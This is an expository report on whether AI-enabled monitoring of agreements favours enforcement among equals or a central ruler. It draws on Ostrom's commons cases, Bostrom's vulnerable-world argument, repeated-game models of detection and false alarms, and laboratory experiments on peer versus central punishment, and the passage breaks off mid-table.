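# Whether AI-enabled monitoring favors distributed enforcement or a central ruler

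## The question and the steps of enforcement

Enforcing an agreement means detecting violations and penalizing those responsible. The members of a group can enforce an agreement on one another, or a single ruler can enforce it on all of them. Satellite-image analysis, the tracking of computer chips and automated audits, all of which draw on artificial intelligence (AI), are making violations cheaper to detect. This might help equals police one another, but it might also help one overseer rule them. Whoever runs the sensors and software may also gain power over everyone who depends on those systems.

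The need for enforcement comes from competition. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the AI governance researcher Guive Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Farming fed more people from the same land than foraging did, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers. Assadi offers this only as a plausible reading of the evidence. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he noted that nobody from the period left memoirs saying they had not wanted to farm.

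The same could happen with AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that states may refuse to limit their own advanced AI if they cannot trust others to limit theirs, because a state that held back alone could end up at a strategic disadvantage.

### What could limit competition

Assadi names three conditions, any one of which might prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. Strong multilateral coordination could let a group of states stop one another from adopting them. A strong defensive advantage, meaning that defense is much easier than attack, would let each community ignore its competitors and live as it liked. If an unchosen future is certain when all three are missing, its probability is at least the product of the chances that each is missing, given that the ones before it are. Someone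 who thinks each is as likely to be missing as not must then accept at least a 12.5 percent chance of a future nobody picked. (Those numbers are only an illustration; he advocates no particular estimate.)

World government and coordination both depend on monitoring, because a ban on something people can do in secret binds only those who would have obeyed anyway. Drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, Assadi gives two reasons why coordination among equals can also fail, even when the parties are rational and a bargain would benefit them all. The first is hidden information. States that cannot see each other's strength may find no settlement that both prefer to a fight. The second is weak commitment. Two countries may agree that one of them has a 60 percent chance of winning a war and divide the disputed resources accordingly, but nothing stops the favored country from making new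 demands once its share has strengthened it.

Monitoring can reveal some of the hidden facts, but it helps less with commitment. A promise is more credible when others will notice a breach, though noticing achieves little unless the violator then faces consequences. When defense has a strong advantage over attack, these problems don't arise because there is no agreement to keep. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands may have been in that position before ships could reach them.

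In this report, monitoring means collecting information about what an actor does, and verification means using that information to judge whether the actor is keeping a stated rule. Enforcement has four steps: detecting an act, attributing it to someone, deciding that it breaks a rule, and punishing whoever did it. Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. A satellite image may show a large new data center but not who runs it. Knowing who runs it does not establish whether the computing inside breaks a treaty. Treaty members may all agree that one of them cheated and still not punish it.

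### Equals who do all four steps

In distributed enforcement, the members of a group detect and punish one another's violations, with no superior over them. In *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) describes a working example at Alanya, on the southern coast of Turkey. About 100 fishers worked the inshore waters there, many in two- or three-person boats. By the early 1970s they were fighting over the best fishing spots, at times violently, and the competition was raising everyone's costs.

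Members of the local cooperative developed a system through more than a decade of trial and error. Each September the fishers list everyone with a license and every usable fishing site, with the sites far enough apart that one net does not block the fish from the next. They draw lots for starting sites. From September to January each fisher moves one site east every day, and from January to May one site west, so that all get equal chances at the migrating fish.

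Detection takes the fishers almost no effort. A fisher whose turn it is at a good site will arrive early and find any intruder. Attribution is as easy, since the intruder is a neighbor. The list and the rotation settle whose site it is that day. The rightful holder is willing to use force to punish an intruder, and the others back him because they will want the same support when their own turn comes at a good site. There have been few breaches, and the fishers have dealt with them at the local coffeehouse. *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case file in Arizona State University's SES Library, also lists social sanctions and exclusion from future lotteries as possible penalties.

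Assadi cites Alanya as coordination that required no outside power. The fishers do watch and punish without one, but their rules have some official support. National law gave cooperatives jurisdiction over "local arrangements", and the fishers lodge their signed list with the mayor and the gendarme. The officials' acceptance gives the list some standing, although according to SES Library it is not legally binding. The latest observations in the SES Library file date from 1985, and its contributors could find no update. The case shows that equals can do all four steps, but not how long they can keep doing them.

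Alanya also had an unusual advantage, because under its rotation the person at each good site was the one with the most to lose from someone else's cheating. AI agreements lack this advantage. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, compares checking them to arms control, where information about a rival may be incomplete, sensitive and deliberately obscured. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes into account that states might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks.

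### The argument for near-universal surveillance

Punishment like Alanya's works on people who expect to remain part of the community. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worries about people whom no penalty would stop. He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first acquires much stronger means of control. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

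In one of his thought experiments, making a nuclear bomb takes only glass, metal and a battery. A few people would use one no matter what happened to them afterward, so states would have to catch them while they were still preparing. In another, a new weapon gives whoever strikes first such an advantage that states themselves become the danger. Domestic surveillance does little to reduce that danger and might increase it. Containing it requires global governance strong enough to hold states to an agreement. He argues that general protection requires both near-universal surveillance and effective global governance.

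In Bostrom's hypothetical "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the feed in real time and sends anything suspicious to an officer in a monitoring station, who decides how to respond and can send a drone or a police unit. One system carries out all four steps of enforcement: the cameras detect, the tag identifies its wearer, the officer judges and the police arrest. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world output.

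He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question and gives no overall verdict on whether anyone should build such a system. His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority very strongly condemns, and to resolve disputes between states where failure would mean devastation. He grants that despots could use the same tools against rebellion. Even a system on standby risks what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", in which someone could gain total control by switching on machinery that already exists. As a partial safeguard he suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties would have to approve before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision.

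The argument is for very reliable enforcement, and a ruler is only one way to get it. Multilateral institutions would provide it if they were powerful enough. So, in theory, would one superpower that could impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency. Most states presumably respond to penalties, so their motives are closer to the fishers' than to the lone bomb-maker's. States are also few and long-lasting, unlike lone bomb-makers, though one state could do vastly more harm than a fisher.

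### A hired enforcer is not a ruler

The term "singleton" can describe either central rule or distributed enforcement. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic. Even a moral code would qualify if it spread to everyone because its followers favor one another, provided that they can monitor and enforce compliance well enough and that the code is detailed enough to coordinate what they do. That would be something like Alanya on the scale of a planet. So when Bostrom suggests that better surveillance might help a singleton to form and to last, he is not predicting a ruler.

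A central ruler here means a single actor that monitors and punishes everyone else and that the others can neither overrule nor remove. A specialized enforcer is a body whose job is to punish violations, but it depends on the group's support and the group can replace it.

Ostrom shows the difference with a small game. Two herders share a meadow. If both limit their animals, each earns 10. If both overgraze, each earns 0. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder earns more by overgrazing whatever the other does, so both overgraze and earn 0. The standard remedy is an outside authority that fines overgrazers. Ostrom's alternative is for the herders to write their own contract, which takes effect only if both agree, and pay someone to enforce it. The enforcer has power over a herder who cheats, but if the fee reaches 10 for each herder, the contract leaves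 them no better off than overgrazing and neither will sign. They can also choose whichever enforcer charges least.

Evidence that a group does better when somebody has the job of punishing is easily mistaken for evidence that it needs a ruler it cannot dismiss. Ostrom quotes the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who held that people must answer to "a coercive force outside their individual psyches" and called that force a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's sovereign. An arbitrator whom the herders hire and can dismiss also fits that description. Ostrom reports the opposite mistake too, in which analysts who see no government agency at work sometimes presume that there is no enforcement at all.

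### Missed violations and false alarms

Whoever punishes will sometimes get it wrong, either because monitoring fails to report a real violation (a missed violation) or because it reports one that did not happen (a false alarm). Suppose that an authority in the herder game fines overgrazers 2 units. With perfect information the fine works, because a herder who cheats on a cooperative neighbor earns 9 instead of the 10 that honesty would bring. But suppose the authority judges correctly only 70 percent of the time, so that it misses 30 percent of cheats and fines 30 percent of honest herders. Cheating on a cooperative neighbor then brings 9.6 on average, compared with 9.4 for honesty. Both herders overgraze and end up with an average of −1.4 each after fines, which is worse than having no authority. Ostrom calculates that avoiding this outcome requires more than 75 percent accuracy.

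More generally, her payoffs imply that the chance of fining a cheat must exceed the chance of fining an honest herder by more than 50 percentage points. An authority that fined every cheat would still fail to deter cheating if it also fined most honest herders. A larger fine would reduce the required gap, but an honest herder fined by mistake would lose more.

How many errors a system can tolerate depends on the harm at stake. Bostrom observes that if the problem is gradual global warming, a few polluters can be allowed to escape. If one person can destroy a city, almost no missed violation is tolerable, and he expects that after a few such attacks the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Recourse, the ability of a monitored party to contest a finding, then matters a great deal. A fisher at Alanya can argue with his accusers as an equal. In the Panopticon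 sketch, the officer may ask the wearer for an explanation, and others watch the officers for abuse, but the sketch mentions no appeal.

Someone can also introduce errors on purpose. Assadi recounts a 2015 programming contest, run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, in which entrants wrote software for checking whether an object was a real nuclear warhead. The code had to look harmless to expert readers but give false results. The winning program would accept an object with very little fissile material as a warhead, so a state could take credit for dismantling fakes and keep its real weapons.

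### Three possible answers

If compliance is easy to verify, equals may not need a ruler to enforce their agreements. Much recent work on AI treaties fits that hope. Harack argues that the United States and China could verify each other's compliance without giving up secrets. One side would run an agreed test on its private data, and the other would see only the result and proof that the right test ran on the right data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes mechanisms on AI chips that would act as a trusted third party between states and could optionally enforce rules automatically. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that many agreements appear verifiable without speculative advances in technology.

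These claims are about rivals checking one another. We can infer from them that a ruler is unnecessary only if punishment works too. There are also doubts about the checking. Harack would not bet on current commercial tools against a great power that tried hard to break them, and Assadi thinks it is too early to be very confident that future technology will favor transparency over deception.

Cheap monitoring may instead let a ruler enforce rules without people's consent. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) warned that AI could erase many practical advantages of democracy. In a passage excerpted by Democracy Digest, he reasons that machine learning improves with more data, so AI might make centralized systems far more efficient than diffuse ones. Harari is writing about information processing, so applying his argument to enforcement is again an inference,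 but Ostrom's work gives it some unexpected support. Much of her case against distant authorities is that they know too little and have to rely on hired monitors. In some countries that nationalized village forests, the agencies could not employ enough foresters to enforce their rules, and paid the ones they had so badly that many took bribes. Automated monitoring could ease both problems, but it would not affect her other point, that people who write their own contract can refuse a bad one.

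Or the result may depend on who controls the sensors, chips, software, data stores and access rights that monitoring relies on. Harari leans this way when he proposes keeping too much data from collecting in too few hands, and structured transparency rests on a similar idea. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) makes the point most concretely, in considering how rival states could come to trust governance mechanisms on AI chips. An international body could oversee the chips' production, or each key member state could do so independently, or both. The paper advises against letting one bloc alone design the processor that governs another bloc's chips, because a deliberate flaw in the part that licenses a chip to operate might let the designer restrict those chips in ways their owners never agreed to.

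## How better information changes enforcement among equals

Ostrom's two herders play a single round, so any penalty for overgrazing has to come from someone else. Parties who deal with each other repeatedly can punish a cheat themselves by refusing to cooperate with him again. Game theorists model such dealings as repeated games, and a simple one is enough to work out how good monitoring must be before equals can do without an enforcer.

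### How accurate monitoring has to be

Suppose each member of an agreement gains b in every period when everyone cooperates. A member who cheats gains an extra g once. If monitoring reports a violation, the members stop cooperating for good and earn nothing from then on. Monitoring detects cheating with probability p and raises a false alarm with probability q in a period when nobody cheats. Members value the next period at δ times the present one, where δ is between 0 and 1.

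Let V be what the agreement is worth to an honest member while it lasts. That member gets b now and, unless a false alarm ends everything, has the same agreement again next period:

V = b + δ(1 − q)V, so V = b / (1 − δ(1 − q))

A member who cheats once gets b + g now and keeps the agreement with probability 1 − p, which is worth b + g + δ(1 − p)V in all. Honesty pays at least as well if

g ≤ δ(p − q)b / (1 − δ(1 − q))

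The left side is the temptation to cheat, and the right side is the extra risk of collapse that cheating brings, multiplied by the discounted value of the agreement. If cheating once is not worthwhile, neither is cheating repeatedly. The threat to stop cooperating is also believable, since nobody gains by cooperating alone after the others have stopped.

If b = 1, g = 4 and δ = 0.9 and there are no false alarms, the agreement is worth 10 and the detection probability p must reach about 0.44, so the group can miss more than half of all violations and still deter them. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, an honest group loses its agreement by mistake after 20 periods on average. The agreement is then worth only about 6.9, and p must reach about 0.69. At 10 percent, p must reach 0.94. Above roughly 11 percent, even catching every violation would not deter cheating, because the agreement is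 too likely to collapse anyway.

Operators can often make automated monitoring more or less sensitive, and more sensitivity can make an agreement harder to enforce. In this example, a system that catches 70 percent of cheats with 5 percent false alarms just meets the condition. If its operators tune it to catch 85 percent with 10 percent false alarms, the largest gain from cheating that it can deter falls from about 4.03 to 3.55, and the agreement fails. More patient parties need less detection. With no false alarms, p must be at least 0.21 when δ is 0.95, but it must be 1 when δ is 0.8.

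A general limit points the same way. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved that in any equilibrium of a repeated game with noisy monitoring,

gain from cheating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance )

Payoff variance is how much a member's payoff fluctuates while everyone follows the equilibrium. Payoffs fluctuate because, under noisy monitoring, they must depend on the signals to give members an incentive to comply. Detectability measures how much the signals change when someone cheats. For an alarm that either sounds or stays silent, it equals (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)), where p is the probability that the alarm sounds when someone cheats and q is the probability that it sounds when no one does. An alarm that catches 60 percent of cheats with a 10 percent false alarm rate scores about 2.8. One that catches 55 percent with a 5 percent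 false alarm rate scores about 5.3, so it is the better basis for enforcement even though it catches fewer cheats.

Larger groups need more information in total to sustain cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, found that if the available information grows too slowly relative to the number of members, given their patience, members act almost as if there were no future. With somewhat more information than that minimum, random audits that give every member the same chance of being checked in each period can support cooperation. Cheap automated checks could therefore matter more in an agreement among hundreds of companies than in one among a few states, though this is an inference from the theory.

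Real agreements can use milder penalties than ending cooperation forever. A temporary suspension lets a group recover from a false alarm, but deters less. The group can also move future benefits from the suspect to the other members. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, work out such a scheme for two firms that have agreed to tell each other about security breaches. If only one firm's rating suggests it is hiding something, its expected future payoff goes down and the other's goes up. If both look honest, nothing changes. Firms that are patient enough can then come close to full cooperation despite errors in the ratings.

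Such transfers work only if the evidence shows which member cheated. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) has an example in which players can respond to suspected cheating only by destroying value, not by shifting it from the apparent cheat to the apparently honest player. They fall short of full cooperation no matter how patient they are.

### Why a shared record helps

The condition above assumes that everyone responds to a violation together, which is hard if each member has only private suspicions. Suppose one member of a group of four cheats, and the other three watch independently, each with a 70 percent chance of noticing. All three notice about 34 percent of the time, and all three miss it about 3 percent of the time. In the remaining 63 percent of cases, only some of them notice. If a member who noticed withdraws cooperation from the group, that member looks like the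 cheat to any partner who saw nothing. Members who notice a violation may therefore prefer to do nothing.

A record that everyone can see removes that problem even when it contains mistakes, because the members all make the same mistake at the same time. In Naghizadeh and Liu's model of breach reporting, firms have good reasons to hide their failures, such as the risk of losing customers or seeing their share price fall. A government or research group rates each firm's honesty and publishes the ratings. This monitor is central but does not rule, because the firms themselves punish one another based on the published history.

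The firms may not need it, because Naghizadeh and Liu show that a platform on which firms report their private beliefs about one another can also support cooperation. Pooling reports can also improve accuracy. If each of three observers catches 70 percent of cheats and has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a majority vote among them catches about 78 percent with a false-alarm rate of about 0.7 percent. In the worked example above, that would raise the largest temptation the group can deter from about 4.0 to about 6.6. The calculation assumes honest votes and independent errors. Observers who rely on the same images or software will tend to make the same errors, and a vote will correct far fewer of them.

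Theory gives some support to putting information in one place. Sugaya and Wolitzky model a neutral mediator who receives every signal and privately advises each player what to do. This arrangement can support every outcome that any other distribution of the same signals can. But the mediator only gives advice and has no power to punish anyone. The model also assumes the mediator is neutral, so the result does not cover cases where the holder of the information wants something for itself.

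The record also has to be hard to alter. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, models a large population whose members meet new partners every period and know them only by their records. If members can erase entries, those who expect to stay long almost never cooperate. A member who can always restore yesterday's record can't end up worse off than yesterday, so the only reason left to cooperate is to try to improve their standing. Standing can't improve forever, so this incentive runs out after a limited number of periods. Letting members add false entries has the same effect when signals are noisy. When signals are perfectly accurate and members can add entries but not erase them, permanent punishment can still support full cooperation. States fit this model badly because they are few and know one another, but a treaty record that its subjects could edit could have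 a similar problem.

### Why members may leave punishment to others

Ending an agreement takes no special effort, but it hurts the innocent members along with the cheat. A targeted penalty spares them, but whoever imposes it usually loses something by doing so, while everyone benefits from deterring the next violation. Each member would therefore prefer that someone else impose it. Economists call leaving enforcement to others a second-order free-rider problem, the first-order problem being cheating on the agreement itself.

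Better information does not solve the problem of getting members to punish violations. Purely selfish members could see every violation and still punish none of them if punishing left the punisher worse off. The fishers at Alanya had a personal stake in stopping intruders, but when the harm from a violation is spread thinly over many parties, nobody has as strong a reason to act. States often also have diplomatic reasons to hold back.

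People in laboratory experiments are less selfish than the theory assumes. Many will pay to punish someone who exploits the group, even a stranger. When information is poor, this willingness can do harm.

### Peers, an authority or no punishment

In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) let people choose who would punish them. They divided 330 participants, mostly students in Bonn, into 30 populations, each with ten citizens and one randomly chosen authority. In every period, each citizen received 20 units and decided how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and shared it equally among the citizens who had chosen the same institution. If all ten citizens chose the same institution and contributed everything, each would have 32 units instead of 20. But in a group that size, each unit contributed returned only 0.16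 to the giver, so a selfish citizen would give nothing.

The experiment lasted 32 periods, and every four periods the citizens chose among three institutions. One had no punishment. Under peer punishment, any citizen could spend 1 unit to take 3 from another. Under central punishment, only the authority could punish, at the same rate and at the citizens' expense. The authority's pay rose with its citizens' contributions and did not fall when it punished. Citizens could not overrule or remove the authority, which made it a central ruler within its own institution. But they could leave at the next choice, whereas nobody could leave a world government.

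After each round of contributions, everyone in an institution, including the authority, saw the same signals of what each of the others had given. The signals were always right in ten populations, right 90 percent of the time in another ten, and right 50 percent of the time in the last ten. A wrong signal showed a different amount, picked at random.

In the first phase, most people chose the institution without punishment, whatever the quality of the signals, but many switched later. Over the whole experiment, peer punishment was the most common choice under perfect information, the three institutions attracted similar shares at 90 percent accuracy, and the institution without punishment was the most common choice at 50 percent. The table shows the average contribution out of 20 in each institution, with the average profit in brackets.

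| Signals correct | Peer punishment | Central punishment | No punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.4 (31.6) | 14.4 (29.2) | 5.8 (26.1) |
| 90% | 16.6 (28.8) | 14.8 (27.9) | 4.7 (25.5) |
| 50% | 9.8 (25.9) | 9.0 (25.7) | 4.0 (25.4) |

Under perfect information, contributions were significantly higher with peer punishment than with the authority. With noisy signals, the difference was small and no longer significant. Citizens chose their own institution, so the comparison partly reflects differences between the people who chose each one. At 50 percent accuracy, both kinds of punishment more than doubled contributions but added almost nothing to profits.

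The evidence about which institution people preferred is weaker than the pattern of choices suggests. Choices differed significantly between the three levels of accuracy (p = 0.029), but Nicklisch and colleagues also tested whether the three institutions were equally popular within each level. With perfect information, they could not reject equal popularity (p = 0.196), although the result for the final phase was close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). At 50 percent accuracy, no punishment had a clear lead over the whole experiment (p = 0.003) but not in the final phase (p = 0.538). At 90 percent, central punishment led by a small margin that could easily be chance. With only ten populations at each level, a moderate preference would be hard to detect.

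### What noise does to punishment

Nicklisch and colleagues also calculated how much punishment it takes to deter cheating. If c citizens are each supposed to contribute ḡ, and the signals are correct with probability λ, then someone whose signal shows a smaller contribution s must receive

(10c − 16)(ḡ − s) / (3c(11λ − 1))

punishment points, each of which removes 3 units. The formula holds for more than two citizens. The 11 is there because a citizen could contribute eleven different amounts, so a signal that is right one time in eleven is no better than a guess, and no amount of punishment based on it can deter anyone.

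Suppose ten citizens should each contribute 20, and a signal indicates that one of them gave nothing. If signals are perfect, the formula gives a penalty of 5.6 points, which removes 16.8 units, exactly what a citizen gains by keeping all 20. The penalty rises to 6.3 points at 90 percent accuracy and 12.4 at 50 percent.

Those penalties also fall on honest people whose signals are wrong. The formula implies that at 90 percent accuracy, in a group where everybody contributes fully, each citizen would lose about 1.4 units per period to mistaken penalties and the cost of imposing them. Full cooperation is worth 12 units more than none, so it would still leave a net gain. At 50 percent accuracy, each citizen would lose about 13.7 units, which is more than cooperation brings in. The penalties would also take about 34 points per period, and the authority had at most 30 to spend.

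Real punishers followed the formula only in part. When signals were always or usually right, the authorities on average set penalties close to those it prescribes. Peers punished apparent cheats more harshly than necessary, even though they paid for the punishment themselves. When signals were 50 percent accurate, punishment was generally too weak to deter cheating and depended little on the signal.

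People also became more likely to move to the authority when their peers mistakenly punished cooperative citizens more, and vice versa. At 90 percent accuracy, peers gave a citizen who contributed everything 0.48 punishment points on average, while the authority gave 0.27.

Authorities differed a good deal. Nicklisch and colleagues called an authority "good" if it punished people with above-average signals less often than peers in the same population did. Good authorities attracted more citizens than bad ones at every level of accuracy and kept them longer. They were the most popular institution by the end when signals were imperfect, but less popular than peer punishment when information was perfect. The overall difference between good and bad authorities was only marginally significant (p = 0.064), but at 90 percent accuracy, where four of the ten authorities counted as good, popularity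 was strongly linked to sparing cooperators.

Moderately bad information made people willing to accept a central punisher, provided that it left cooperators alone. Raising the information's accuracy from 90 to 100 percent removed much of the punisher's appeal. Nicklisch and colleagues suggest that something similar may have happened in history. In their account, people in small early societies could see nearly everything their neighbors did and punished one another directly. They handed the job to authorities as societies grew and became harder to observe. Nicklisch and colleagues thought new media that make behavior more visible might reverse the trend, but that it was too early to tell.

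### When nobody can choose or leave

People may prefer an authority even if it is no more effective, and those who opt for one may be readier to cooperate in the first place. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, therefore assigned participants to a system instead of letting them choose. They put 240 students in 48 groups of five, each with four contributors and one authority, and kept the groups together for 30 rounds. In half of the groups, the contributors could punish one another; in the rest, only the authority could punish. The signals were right 100, 75 or 50 percent of the time. Punishment had the same costs and effects in both systems, so the main difference was who decided on it.

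Peers often punished people who appeared to have contributed more than they had themselves. The authorities showed no significant tendency to punish anyone with an above-average signal, possibly because they could not contribute and so had no reason to feel shown up by people who gave a lot. They could still punish a cooperator by mistake when a signal was wrong.

This restraint did not produce more cooperation. Contributions and total earnings did not differ significantly between the two systems with perfect signals or at 50 percent accuracy. With perfect signals, most people already gave nearly everything, which left little room for a difference. At 75 percent accuracy, peer punishment escalated in the early rounds. In the second half of the experiment, the peer groups contributed more than the groups with an authority (p = 0.046), but their total earnings were not significantly higher.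 In the long run, noise reduced contributions under both systems.

Fischer and colleagues conclude that centralizing punishment does not help in itself, and that any advantage must come from other features of the institution. In their experiment, the authorities paid part of the cost of punishing, unlike those in the experiment with free choice, and groups could not escape a poor authority. Each condition had only eight groups, so the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

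### Separating monitoring from punishment

Each of these experiments gave peers and the authority the same signals and changed only who punished. An agreement could also centralize monitoring and leave punishment to the members, or do the opposite. *How to Organize Monitoring and Punishment* (Goeschl, Haberl and Soldà, 2023) tested the combinations on 932 online participants in groups of four. Over five rounds, participants chose how many of 10 tokens to give to a common fund, and a contribution of 8 or more counted as compliance. Checks on each member succeeded two times out of three.

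With decentralized monitoring, each member chose whether to pay one token to see the results, while with centralized monitoring everyone had to pay and everyone saw them. A member caught giving too little could lose a deposit of 6 tokens. Under peer punishment, each of the other members who had seen the result could take 2 tokens of the deposit. Under delegated punishment, the computer took all 6. In a third version, offenders lost the deposit only if they gave it up voluntarily.

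Delegated punishment raised contributions the most, whoever did the monitoring. Contributions under it averaged 7.9 tokens with decentralized monitoring and 7.8 with centralized monitoring, compared with 6.6 in a baseline where members could not see what the others gave. With peer punishment, the averages were 7.0 and 7.2, respectively. Monitoring combined only with self-punishment had no significant effect on contributions.

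Centralizing the monitoring did not systematically increase cooperation under any form of punishment. But it lowered net earnings, because everyone had to pay for it in every round, while members who could choose spent only about 0.55 tokens each. That cost difference came from the experiment's design. A central agency that shared one expensive sensor among many users might well be cheaper than having each of them monitor separately.

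Delegation succeeded under favorable conditions. The delegate was an automatic rule, so it could not be lazy, biased or corrupt. Only members who had given too little could lose anything, so wrongful punishment was impossible (q was zero, in the terms of the repeated game). Delegation also made the penalty larger, because peers often took less than they could. The experiment thus shows the value of a guaranteed penalty for proven violations, but it provides little evidence about giving discretion to a person or government that might misuse it. Delegation also did not significantly raise net earnings when results from the two monitoring systems were combined.

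The peers' behavior shows that cost is not the only obstacle to punishment. Taking tokens from an offender was free once a member had seen the result, yet the average punishment rate under peer enforcement was only 47 percent. Members also left some of the monitoring to others. They paid for the results 64 percent of the time under peer punishment and 50 percent of the time under delegated punishment, where only one member of the group had to pay to trigger the penalty. Free-riding on monitoring did limited damage under delegated punishment because, if four members each pay half of the time and decide independently, all four will fail to pay in only about one round in 16.

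### When better information is for sale

If monitoring becomes cheaper, equals may buy more of it. Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni (2019), in *Trigger-Happy or Precisionist?*, tested this with 240 participants in groups of four who could punish one another over 20 periods. Everyone received free signals that were right half the time. They could pay to raise the accuracy to 75 or 100 percent. Each 25-point increase cost 0.2 units in some groups and 1 unit in others, out of an endowment of 22.

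Participants bought about 1.1 steps of information on average at the low price and about half a step at the high price. Hardly anyone stopped at 75 percent. Someone who wanted only to deter cheating as cheaply as possible would often have stopped there, because the first step saves more on punishment than the second. The all-or-nothing pattern suggests people cared about not punishing the wrong person. Those who bought no information mostly did not punish either.

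The effect of price on cooperation depended on whether members could see who was monitoring. When they could, contributions averaged 15.3 out of 20 at the low price and 9.4 at the high price, a clearly significant difference. When they could not, the averages were 14.7 and 12.7, a difference that might have been due to chance. Visible monitoring seems to work as a warning, but when it is expensive, members can also see that nobody is watching. This is the most direct laboratory evidence that cheaper monitoring helps equals enforce cooperation, though the experiment had no central punisher for comparison.

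### From laboratory groups to states

Because experimenters in the laboratory games assigned the accuracy of signals at random, we can be fairly confident that noise itself reduced cooperation in these groups. The games also reveal behavior that theories assuming selfish players don't predict, such as paying to punish strangers and wanting to punish people who give more than oneself. Governments may not behave the same way. A student who is angry at a free rider can give up a few cents to punish them, but a government has to weigh its trade, its alliances and the risk of war, and many people take part in the decision.

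The experiments also do not directly test the repeated-game condition. They all ended after a set number of rounds, and purely selfish players who know when a game will end have no future cooperation to protect. The participants cooperated largely because of motives such as fairness, reciprocity and anger. States might keep an agreement because its future value exceeds the gain from cheating, as the condition describes, but we can learn little from these games about how strong that reason is.

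Retaliation was also unusually difficult in the two experiments that compared peers with a human authority, because participants' identification numbers were reshuffled every period and they were not told which peer had punished them. A state usually knows who has imposed sanctions on it and can retaliate for years. Participants within each experiment also began with equal resources and equal power to punish, whereas a small state may be unable to hurt a large one. The results may not even hold for people in other places. Nicklisch and colleagues note that punishment of cooperators is unusually rare in Bonn, and that central authorities might be more attractive where it is common.

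The errors in the laboratory games also differed from those that treaty monitors face. Computers generated them at random, and participants knew the exact error rate. A state hiding a data center will try to make its violation look like ordinary activity, or to provoke false alarms until others stop trusting the system. The other parties may not know how often they detect violations. An accuracy of 90 percent in these games is therefore no guide to the accuracy an AI treaty would need.

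## When a specialized enforcer does better than the group

In some of the laboratory games, the authority earned more when citizens contributed more, which gave it a reason to punish free riders. Enforcers outside the laboratory also need a reason to do a burdensome and sometimes dangerous job. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2018), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, model this incentive in a repeated game and work out which arrangement produces the most cooperation. Often, a specialist does all the punishing in that arrangement. But the specialist punishes only because the group will otherwise stop cooperating.

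### Producers, an enforcer and a single punishment

A group has k + 1 members, either all producers or k producers and one enforcer. In each period, every producer decides how much to contribute. Contributing x lowers the producer's payoff by x and raises the payoff of every other member, including the enforcer, by f(x). Each extra unit contributed adds less benefit than the one before. The enforcer then decides whom to punish. Punishing a producer at level y lowers the enforcer's payoff by y and the producer's by g(y). Everyone sees everything that happens, so there are no missed violations or false alarms.

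If the game lasted only one period, no producer would contribute and the enforcer would punish nobody. In a group made up only of producers, the strongest threat is to stop contributing for good after any violation. The highest contribution this threat can sustain, x₀, satisfies

x₀ = δkf(x₀)

where δ is again the value of the next period relative to the present one. A violator saves x₀ in every period from now on, but loses everyone else's contributions from the next period on.

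With an enforcer, the group can do something different. If a producer contributes too little, the enforcer punishes that producer once, immediately. In the next period everyone goes back to contributing, including the violator. If the enforcer fails to punish, all the producers stop contributing for good. The highest contribution x and punishment y under this arrangement satisfy

x = g(y)

y = δkf(x) / (1 − δ)

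The first equation balances what a producer saves by contributing nothing against the harm from the punishment. The second balances what the enforcer saves by not punishing against the contributions it would lose in all later periods. A patient enforcer will give up a lot to punish, because punishing once protects a benefit that continues indefinitely. A producer facing only the group's threat has to contribute in every period to keep the same kind of benefit, so greater patience favors having an enforcer.

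Punishing someone several times for one offense would work less well, because a person who still faced more punishment would be less willing to start contributing again. Spreading out the penalty for each offense would also reduce the total penalty for a producer who never contributes.

### Why adding group punishment can backfire

Violations may not be deterred better if the other producers also withhold their contributions for a while when the enforcer punishes a violator. The enforcer lives on those contributions, so it will spend less on punishing if the reward is a period with almost none.

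Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that group punishment weakens the overall penalty when a unit of the enforcer's spending on punishment would do more than one unit of harm to the violator, and strengthens it when that unit would do less. If the other producers cut their contributions after a violation so that the violator loses one unit of benefit, the enforcer also loses about one unit and is therefore willing to spend one unit less on punishment.

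The table shows the size of the effect in an invented group of ten members, one of them an enforcer, with δ = 0.25 and f(x) = √x. It gives the highest contribution the group can sustain in two cases. In the first, the enforcer acts alone. In the second, the other producers also contribute nothing for one period, while the violator makes amends by contributing as usual.

| Harm per unit the enforcer spends | Enforcer alone | Enforcer and group |
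|---|---|---|
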